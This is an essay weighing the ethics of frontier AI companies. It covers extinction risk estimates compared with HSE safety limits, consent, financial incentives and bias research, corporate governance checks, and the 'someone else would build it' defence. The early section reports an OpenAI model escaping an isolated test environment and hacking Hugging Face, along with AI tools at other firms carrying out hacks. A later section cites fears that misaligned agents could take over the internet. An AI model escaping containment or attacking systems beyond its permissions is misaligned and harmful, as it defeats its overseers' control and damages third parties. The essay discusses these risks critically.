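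Actual results are most useful for deciding whether to trust a company, but good results are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious accident at each launch, and a careful one has a 1 in 200 chance. The careless developer would get through ten launches without an accident about 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for the careful one, so ten clean launches are only slight evidence of care. An accident at any one launch is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because it is ten times as likely with the careless developer.

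In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped an isolated environment during testing and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta admitted within weeks that their AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. These incidents are good reason to doubt the three companies' ability to contain their models. A company that has reported no such incidents may be more careful, but it may also be luckier or less open.

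A record of past results doesn't help with the worst risk, human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Anyone judging a developer for risking extinction has to rely on estimates made beforehand.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon's complaint against Anthropic and OpenAI rested on estimates of this kind. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training their models, wrote that the people building AI believed it “could kill us all by the end of the decade”, and that executives who sounded measured in public expressed fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he suggested a temporary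 ban on making models more capable.

When Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, he was judging the risk of the whole project rather than harm that had already happened. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, though he expected pressure to make companies “cut corners”, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

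In the same post in which he said that Anthropic's fears were earnest, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was “not clearly on track” to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his personal view, not an official Anthropic figure.

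Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, recommended Coxon's posts in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate “not unreasonable”. Zeteo praised Coxon for leaving but called it “capitalist nihilism” for people like Hubinger to keep developing a technology they thought might end humanity. It also repeated the suspicion that such forecasts are hype to raise share prices. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from that, because he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

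Prospect objected that hardly anyone had questioned where the estimates came from, because people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. The complaint is fair, because skill at training models doesn't make someone good at predicting the fate of humanity, and nobody has a record of past extinctions to calculate the odds from. Prospect's writer thinks the deeper problem is the framing, and quotes the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who warns against building regulation around “a future fantasy”. But calling the danger a fantasy assumes that it is very unlikely, and that assumption needs an argument as much as Hubinger's 10% estimate does.

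### Comparing the estimate with a safety limit

Converting Hubinger's figure to an annual risk lets us compare it with the risks that a safety regulator accepts. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10% and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%, which leaves a risk of about 1.05% a year.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, set out its limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people* in 2001. When someone imposes a risk on members of the public in the wider interest of society, the most HSE would normally tolerate is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's figure is about a hundred times that. It would roughly double an average person's yearly risk of dying, which HSE puts at around 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime. In June 2025 HSE said it did not intend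 to change the principles behind these limits.

HSE has a separate test for accidents that could kill many people at once. It suggests that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Hubinger's yearly figure for the death of everyone is about fifty times higher.

(Zeteo says that a draft bill Anthropic supports would have regulators block models that might kill more than 50 people, and describes this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair. HSE's test starts at 50 deaths too, and nobody takes it as permission to kill 49.)

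The comparison leaves out a lot. HSE designed the test for large accidents around industrial sites. It calls its limits guidelines and says they “rarely bite” because most industries do far better. Spreading the risk evenly over the years is also unrealistic. Hubinger and Coxon both say today's models are not the danger, so on their view the risk is much lower than 1% this year and higher later.

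The figure also covers all AI, and no single company is responsible for all of it. A company's share would have to be below about 1% of the total to come under HSE's limit, although the total wouldn't necessarily fall by that share if the company stopped.

Hubinger's estimate is also one person's judgement and may well be wrong, but it would have to be about a hundred times too high for AI development as a whole to meet the limit. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this decade at 1% is far more optimistic than he is, and would still find the risk to be ten times the limit.

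Hubinger's estimate is direct evidence of what one senior person at Anthropic expects, so it bears on how much to blame him and any colleagues who agree. Whether Anthropic's work is permissible depends instead on whether the evidence supports a figure anywhere near his.

### Consent and benefits

Even a small risk may wrong people who never agreed to it. Coxon called the race to superintelligence a “hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack”. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed this kind of objection in detail. He criticises the usual method of adding up everyone's expected harms and benefits, because it lets a large gain for one person justify endangering someone else who gains nothing. Hansson starts instead from each person's right not to have others put her at risk.

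If that right were absolute, nobody could drive a car. Hansson also doesn't think that everyone affected must consent, since one refusal could then stop almost anything. He allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine, and we both benefit from the roads. AI development today doesn't seem to be such a system. Everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction, but a few companies choose how much risk to run, and their shareholders stand to gain most.

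Developers can reply that delay also kills people. If advanced AI would speed up medicine, some patients will die waiting for treatments that a slower industry produces too late, and they have not consented to the delay. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year and saves many more. But the risk of death from electricity is about one in a million per year, about ten thousand times lower than the risk in Hubinger's estimate.

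How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes people. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI medicine would save ten million lives a year, and that the industry could spend one more year on safety before building its most dangerous systems. Ten million people would die because of the delay. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. If Hubinger is right about the danger, a useful year of safety work could easily do that. If the true risk is one in a million, no amount of safety work could, and the delay would be a terrible mistake. The argument from medicine is therefore strongest against a long ban that makes nobody safer.

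This calculation still adds up lives in the way Hansson objects to. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 10% chance of death for a chance of a cure, but she can't accept it for her neighbours. HSE deals with the conflict by using both approaches. Above its upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below the limit, it weighs the benefits of further precautions against their cost. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis but also tells officials to find out what the public is worried about.

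A developer that appeals to exceptional benefits also has to show that it needs the dangerous systems to deliver them. AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that won its makers a Nobel prize, only predicts the shapes of proteins. More general systems may well do more for medicine, but only the extra lives they would save count in favour of taking the extra risk.

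## What incentives show and what they excuse

Many people who judge an AI model's likely dangers or usefulness gain or lose money depending on the answer. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the money influences a particular person, but they can often find out how much is at stake. Contracts show what a company earns by launching early, share registers show what an executive loses if the share price falls, and a company's charter shows who could overrule that executive.

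Incentives also help predict what large numbers of people will do. Suppose a company pays its 100 managers a bonus for launching on time, and 70 of them cut their safety tests short, when only 20 would have done so without the bonus. The bonus explains 50 of the shortened tests, although nobody can say which 50.

### How a stake changes judgement

A stake in an outcome can distort people's judgement without making them dishonest. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments in which pairs of students argued over a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the driver had to pay the motorcyclist $30,560, the award a judge had chosen after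 reading the same file.

Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if they came close, so they had a reason to be objective. But *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the early experiments, students playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as high, on average, as those playing the driver.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that people evaluate information selectively, in favour of their own side. The effect may be smaller than this suggests.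 *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment that found a difference in the same direction, but so much smaller that one of the statistical tests favoured no effect.

*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 instead of $21,800. Telling people about the bias, which the researchers had tried earlier, made no difference. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

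*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) tested the same remedy on law students. The remedy reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would decide, but not in their views about what settlement would be fair. If AI executives are similar, writing out the case against a launch might improve their forecast of an accident but still leave them convinced that the public ought to bear the risk.

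Incentives can also bias professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors to judge five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the firm had hired them approved 29% of its accounts, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%. In further experiments, people who had represented one side in public were still biased towards it in private, even when they could earn money for being accurate, so they apparently believed what they had said.

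The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

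The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may get favourable results by comparing their own treatment with a weak one. They may also pay mostly for trials of products they already expect to work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias. But Lundh and colleagues think the standard checks miss a bias, and they found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results.

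AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models and choose how to describe the results. An assessor should therefore ask who chose a test and what the developer decided not to test, even if the test is well run. She should ask the same questions about critics' findings, because a campaign group that raises money by warning about AI also has a stake in what it finds.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

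Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, and each of his six co-founders held nearly as many, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. His shares were worth about $20 billion at the November offer price of $83, so a safety scandal that cut the price by a tenth would cost him about $2 billion, and a long delay might cost him as much. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge reduces what they stand to gain personally, but someone who plans to give money to causes he cares about still has a reason to want more to give.

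After Anthropic's listing, the Irish Times column *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* said that in the AI business, reducing the threat of extinction comes second to "making a quick buck". The founders' share sales are weak evidence for that. They sold about 23 million shares, between 1% and 2% of their holdings, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Most of their gains therefore still depend on Anthropic's future share price, though this doesn't prove that they are patient, because founders who sell heavily at a listing frighten buyers away.

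Anthropic also needs revenue. WGCU reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and investors who paid for that growth will expect more of it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* mentions $750 billion in cloud liabilities. Unless Anthropic can cancel or postpone much of that, a long pause would be extremely expensive. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

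In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%.

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so his direct financial stake was then much smaller than Amodei's is now. But his company is also under pressure to sell. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It may list its shares as early as 2027. An executive without shares can still want to meet such targets,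 keep his job and stay ahead of rivals, so shareholdings are only some of the incentives.

### Whether the checks have bound anyone

Anthropic has warned investors that its duty to the public as a public benefit corporation may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. The legal form protects directors who choose to do so but does little to compel them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not members of the public, can sue directors for neglecting that duty. It is hard to find a decision that this legal form forced on Anthropic or OpenAI. A company can also drop the status, as xAI had done by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year.

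On paper, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can now elect a majority. The trust can't dismiss Amodei itself, but it can replace the directors who have that power.

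When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

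The trust has used its power to select directors, but there is no public record of it stopping a decision. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Its own policy required it to consult the trust about the change, and the trustees may have agreed with it. Managers may also drop plans they expect the trust's directors to reject, so the trust could be working well without outsiders seeing it. Anthropic could answer some of these doubts by publishing the trustees' advice on major decisions.

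OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but could not make the decision last. The staff who threatened to leave may have had several reasons to support him, but one incentive was a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. The sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

State officials had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The final terms also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI for money and could have gone to court. The nonprofit is less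 independent, because much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and, when the new structure began, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board.

Some companies rely on founders who hold enough votes to resist investors. In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders “distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission”, according to The Straits Times. But voting control protects founders' bad decisions as well as their good ones, and investors are sometimes more cautious than founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

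### “Blame the incentives, not the people”

In August 2024 the journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*. Her main example was Anthropic, which had presented itself as the responsible developer. She thought the need for enormous investment and the competition with other laboratories had made it behave much like them. She pointed to its efforts to weaken a California safety bill and to complaints that it had collected data from websites against their owners' wishes. She concluded that governments had to change the incentives.

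Anthropic's record since then is mixed. Later that month it said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed another California safety bill, which became law, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In 2026 it withdrew its pledge to pause, but gave up a military contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

The lost contract shows that a large AI company can sometimes make a costly choice on principle. Samuel's argument works better as a prediction of which principles will survive. Anthropic kept a limit even though it lost a customer over it, but gave up a pledge that might have made it lose its place among the leading developers. Even if nobody could run such a company ethically, people could still decline to run one. Someone who replies that a worse person would then take over is making a different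 defence, which doesn't depend on his own incentives.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young explains how serious harm can arise without an obvious culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy struggles to find an affordable place within reach of her job. When she does, she can't raise the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance, and she may become homeless. Everyone she deals with follows the usual rules, and some of them are kind to her. Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which many people, acting within accepted rules for their own purposes, together expose some people to deprivation while giving others more opportunities.

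Young thinks that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in changing the process and their ability to act with others. This responsibility concerns the future and isn't a form of blame. Young feared that blaming a few people would make them defensive and let everyone else ignore their own part.

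Her account fits many of Anthropic's new investors well. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports one estimate that index funds, which automatically buy shares in the companies on a list, will have bought up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Many people saving for retirement will therefore own a little of Anthropic without having decided to. It would be absurd to blame them for the company's next launch, but they could urge their funds to support outside safety checks, even though the founders could outvote the funds.

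Young's account is less helpful to executives who want to blame the system. They have more power than the savers and benefit more, so they have a greater responsibility to change it. Young also thought that people who do identifiable wrongs deserve ordinary blame. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, goes further, arguing that people who keep neglecting their responsibility for the future eventually deserve blame for that neglect. This seems right, since otherwise someone could accept the responsibility every year, never act on it, and never be blamed.

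The psychologist Tal Yarkoni attacks the excuse more directly in a 2018 blog post, *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*. The post is about scientists who exaggerate their findings or run poor studies and then blame the pressure to publish. He objects that people in almost any job could excuse bad behaviour this way, and that scientists rarely have evidence that being honest would ruin their careers. People choose how to respond to incentives, and often they chose the position that exposes them to the incentives.

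Yarkoni's reply applies even better to AI executives than to scientists. A young researcher doesn't decide what universities reward, but Anthropic's founders chose to take investors' money and to list the company. A chief executive who pays her managers bonuses for launching on time creates the incentive they respond to, and she may be more responsible than any of them. But in the example of the hundred managers, 30 ran the full tests despite the bonus, so the other 70 can't claim that it left them no choice.

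The bargaining experiments complicate this reply, because people can't decide to resist a bias they don't notice. But they can learn that people in their position tend to be biased, and plan for it. A developer could ask an outsider to choose the safety tests, or leave the final decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Leaders who could have done this but relied on their own objectivity are at fault, even if they sincerely believed every model was safe.

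### When an incentive is an excuse

An incentive explains a decision only if it made a difference to it. If the chief executive in the earlier example had never heard of the contract on offer to whoever launched first, the contract doesn't explain why she cut the tests short. If she knew about it, an assessor can look at what she did when no such contract was on offer. If she always skips the last five weeks of testing, the contract explains very little.

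An incentive can fully explain a decision without excusing it. Imagine two bank clerks who open a safe for robbers, one because they are pointing a gun at her and the other because they have offered her a share of the money. Both respond to incentives, but only the first has a good excuse. If they refused, the threatened clerk could lose her life, which nobody could reasonably ask her to give up, while the bribed clerk would only miss a chance to get rich.

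Most incentives AI leaders face are more like a bribe than a threat. An executive who gives up $2 billion out of $20 billion is still extremely rich. An employee who would lose her home along with her job has a better excuse, especially if the risk to others is small, she didn't help create the pressure, and she warned someone who could act. The threat of bankruptcy is a harder case. Leaders may feel it as a threat, and many employees would suffer, but that doesn't entitle a company to stay in business by endangering strangers.

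A regulator can act before people have settled who is to blame. If bonuses for launching on time explain most of the missing tests, she can ban the bonuses and then see which managers still cut tests short.

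## The defence that someone else would build it anyway

A chief executive may admit that nothing forced her into the AI business but argue that if she had stayed out, somebody else would have built the same systems, probably with less care. The claim that someone else would have done the same thing is a claim of *replaceability*, and it is usually a weak defence. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had a second driver ready. But AI developers have a better version of the defence, because they say that the world is safer with them in the business than without them.

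### The case for careful people in the lead

The defence is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to help build it. Several companies, in more than one country, can build powerful AI, and if one careful company stays out, the others will carry on. The danger depends partly on how developers train, test and guard their models, so it matters who the developers are. A careful company among the leaders can invent safety methods that rivals copy and tell governments how the newest models behave, but it could do much less from outside.

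Anthropic says almost exactly this in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, and calls its position a bet. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it “in the hands of authoritarian powers”. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic's founders thought they could lower the risk from the whole industry “compared to what it would be if we didn't exist”. Amodei calls the method a “Race to the Top”. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

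Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. OpenAI's founders seem to have been closer to that idea. In a May 2015 email, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

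### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams discussed a similar defence in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins, and if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal.

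If only results matter, George should obviously accept, since his family will have an income and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubts this. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what we fail to stop others doing. George has also built his life around commitments that include his opposition to these weapons, and it seems absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results. The usual reply is that other people may die because George keeps his integrity.

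In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover is more willing to judge by results, but he thinks people who use this defence often overlook some of them, such as the effect on how others behave. He also denies that a contribution can be too small to count. In one example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager can notice what any one bandit took. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit has done as much harm as before. A company that says it speeds up AI too little to matter should therefore consider the combined effect of several companies acting on the same defence.

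George has a better case than most AI developers. He would keep the zealous chemist out by filling the only vacancy, and he would work slowly. Anthropic started an additional laboratory, which competes with OpenAI and pushes it to go faster. To use George's defence, a developer would have to show that it keeps a worse developer out or makes the others more careful.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), take a position between Williams and someone who counts only results. They define complicity as knowingly contributing to a wrong that others commit. It is more serious when the wrong is worse, when the contribution matters more, and when the contributor acts freely or shares the wrongdoers' aims. But they think it can be the right choice overall. One of their cases is the camps Rwandans fled to after the 1994 genocide. Aid workers fed and treated people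 in the camps who would otherwise have died, while men who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and diverted supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, and other sections stayed longer.

Like those who stayed, a developer that joins a race it thinks is dangerous needs some idea of when it would leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice this and then stop.

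### The participation sum

The developers' defence holds only if a company's safety work removes more risk than the company adds by speeding up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the company stays out. If it joins, its safety work removes 1 percentage point, but its acceleration of the race adds 1.5 points. The risk rises to 10.5%, so the company should stay out. If the acceleration adds only half a point, the risk falls to 9.5% and the defence succeeds.

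Whether Anthropic should exist depends on how the two changes compare, not on the starting figure, so Hubinger's estimate of the total danger can't settle the question. The acceleration is probably harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of the company's work rivals would have done anyway. Suppose the company's work on making AI more capable would add 5 points if nobody else would have done it. If rivals would have done 70% of that work just as soon, the company adds 1.5 points. If they would have done 90% of it, the company adds half a point. The defence then depends on whether the right figure is above or below 80%.

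The words "just as soon" matter because a company that builds a system two years before a rival would have takes two years of preparation away from everyone. Amodei himself argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, bringing those abilities forward by the same amount could greatly increase it.

A company that says others would have built its products anyway has to apply the same reasoning to its safety work, though it may be tempted not to. Some of its safety researchers would otherwise have done similar work at a university, for a government or at a rival, so it can take credit only for what would not have happened without it.

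Amodei concedes that “being ahead also accelerates the field”, but thinks Anthropic's record validates its strategy. That record can show what Anthropic did and which of its practices other companies copied, but not how fast they would have moved without Anthropic. Zvi thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even the most responsible company is still far from safe enough.

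Developers know more than anyone else about their own work, but they have a great deal to gain from concluding that someone else would build it anyway. Even a mild form of the bias found in the bargaining experiments could raise a developer's estimate of that chance from 70% to 90%. An outsider with no shares in the company would be a better judge, if the company let her see its evidence.

### When every company thinks it is the careful one

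Suppose four companies make this calculation one after another. Each expects to lower the risk by half a percentage point but raises it by that much instead. After all four have joined, the risk has risen from 10% to 12%. Each can now point to the other three as proof that powerful AI is coming anyway.

The founders of several AI companies each seem to have believed that they would be the most careful developer. They may all have been sincere, but they can't all have been right. OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI before Google did, and Anthropic's wanted to be safer than OpenAI. In 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the same year he founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google.

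The problem could arise even if nobody were biased. If ten groups honestly estimate the effect of starting a company, some will be too optimistic by chance, and those are the groups most likely to start one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Someone about to found a careful AI company should therefore ask why other careful people looked at the same evidence and decided against it.

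When several companies are competing, good intentions may not be enough to keep them careful. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman show why with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all goes well and a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

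A team values winning safely at 1 and disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins safely when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has an advantage of *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*, but it can be completely safe if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level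 of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity fell to 0.2, there would be no danger.

Armstrong and his colleagues also find that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in winning the race. More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

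Armstrong and his colleagues get the 60% by assuming that the first team to finish wins everything, that safety work always slows a team down, and that teams can't make binding agreements, so it isn't a forecast. Amodei would dispute the second assumption, since he thinks responsible practices attract staff and customers. But competition sometimes leads companies to cut back on safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

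Every team in the model wants to avoid disaster, so a new company that cares about safety might make the race more dangerous simply by joining it. But a leader with a large advantage can be safe and still win, so the model gives some support to a careful company that gets well ahead and then slows down.

### A justification, an excuse and a test

"Someone else would build it" can be a justification or an excuse. The justification is that joining the race is right because it lowers the risk. The excuse is that joining is wrong, but the pressure is so great that the company deserves little blame. Developers can switch between the two. When asked why they build AI, they say that they make it safer, and when asked why they build it so fast, they say that they can't slow down alone.

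A company could say both without contradicting itself if it meant that entering the race was right and only its present speed is regrettable. It should then say how fast it would go if its rivals agreed to slow down. The excuse is weaker for entering the race, since Anthropic and xAI had no rivals before they existed.

If a developer builds dangerous AI only because others would build it anyway, it should support binding limits on everyone, including itself, because stopping the others would remove its reason to build. It should want those limits enough to spend money and influence on getting them. A developer that opposes every such limit must have some other reason to build, such as medical benefits or profit. That reason may be a good one, but the developer then has to defend building AI on that basis.

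A company can pass this test without giving anything up by supporting a law that has no chance of passing, and it may gain from supporting one that mainly burdens its rivals. It may also decline to support a bill simply because the bill is bad. Its support is more convincing if the limit would hurt its own business, if outsiders could check that everyone was complying, and if it kept pushing once the law looked likely to pass.

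### Applying the test to Amodei

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear, after the attack on Hugging Face, that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China. He thought the most effective method was to regulate all the leading American companies, because regulation “covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily” (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American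 Conservative).

He became more specific on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also wants companies to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

On the pace of development, Amodei does well on the test. The rules would bind Anthropic, and the waiting period is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out on its own. But he also calls a pause “both infeasible and undesirable”. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others would do, so the other two would apply even if Anthropic were the only AI developer.

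Zvi, taking up a request from Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, competition isn't forcing him to build AI. It could explain only why Anthropic moves faster than he would like, and he needs to show that the benefits of AI justify the risk to people who never agreed to it.

Verification is also difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. A data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies might solve this problem for those companies, but they can't inspect Chinese ones.

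The New Indian Express also objects that Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China by limiting chip exports. In Armstrong's model these aims fit together, because a bigger lead leaves more room for safety. But export limits might increase enmity, which would make the race more dangerous.

### What the companies have done since

Amodei's rivals endorsed the general idea more clearly than the plan. Altman agreed on the need for pacing, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis also agreed, and had already proposed a body to set standards and test the leading models, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or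 Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Because the agreement was a pledge rather than a law, it shows little about whether any of them would accept a binding limit.

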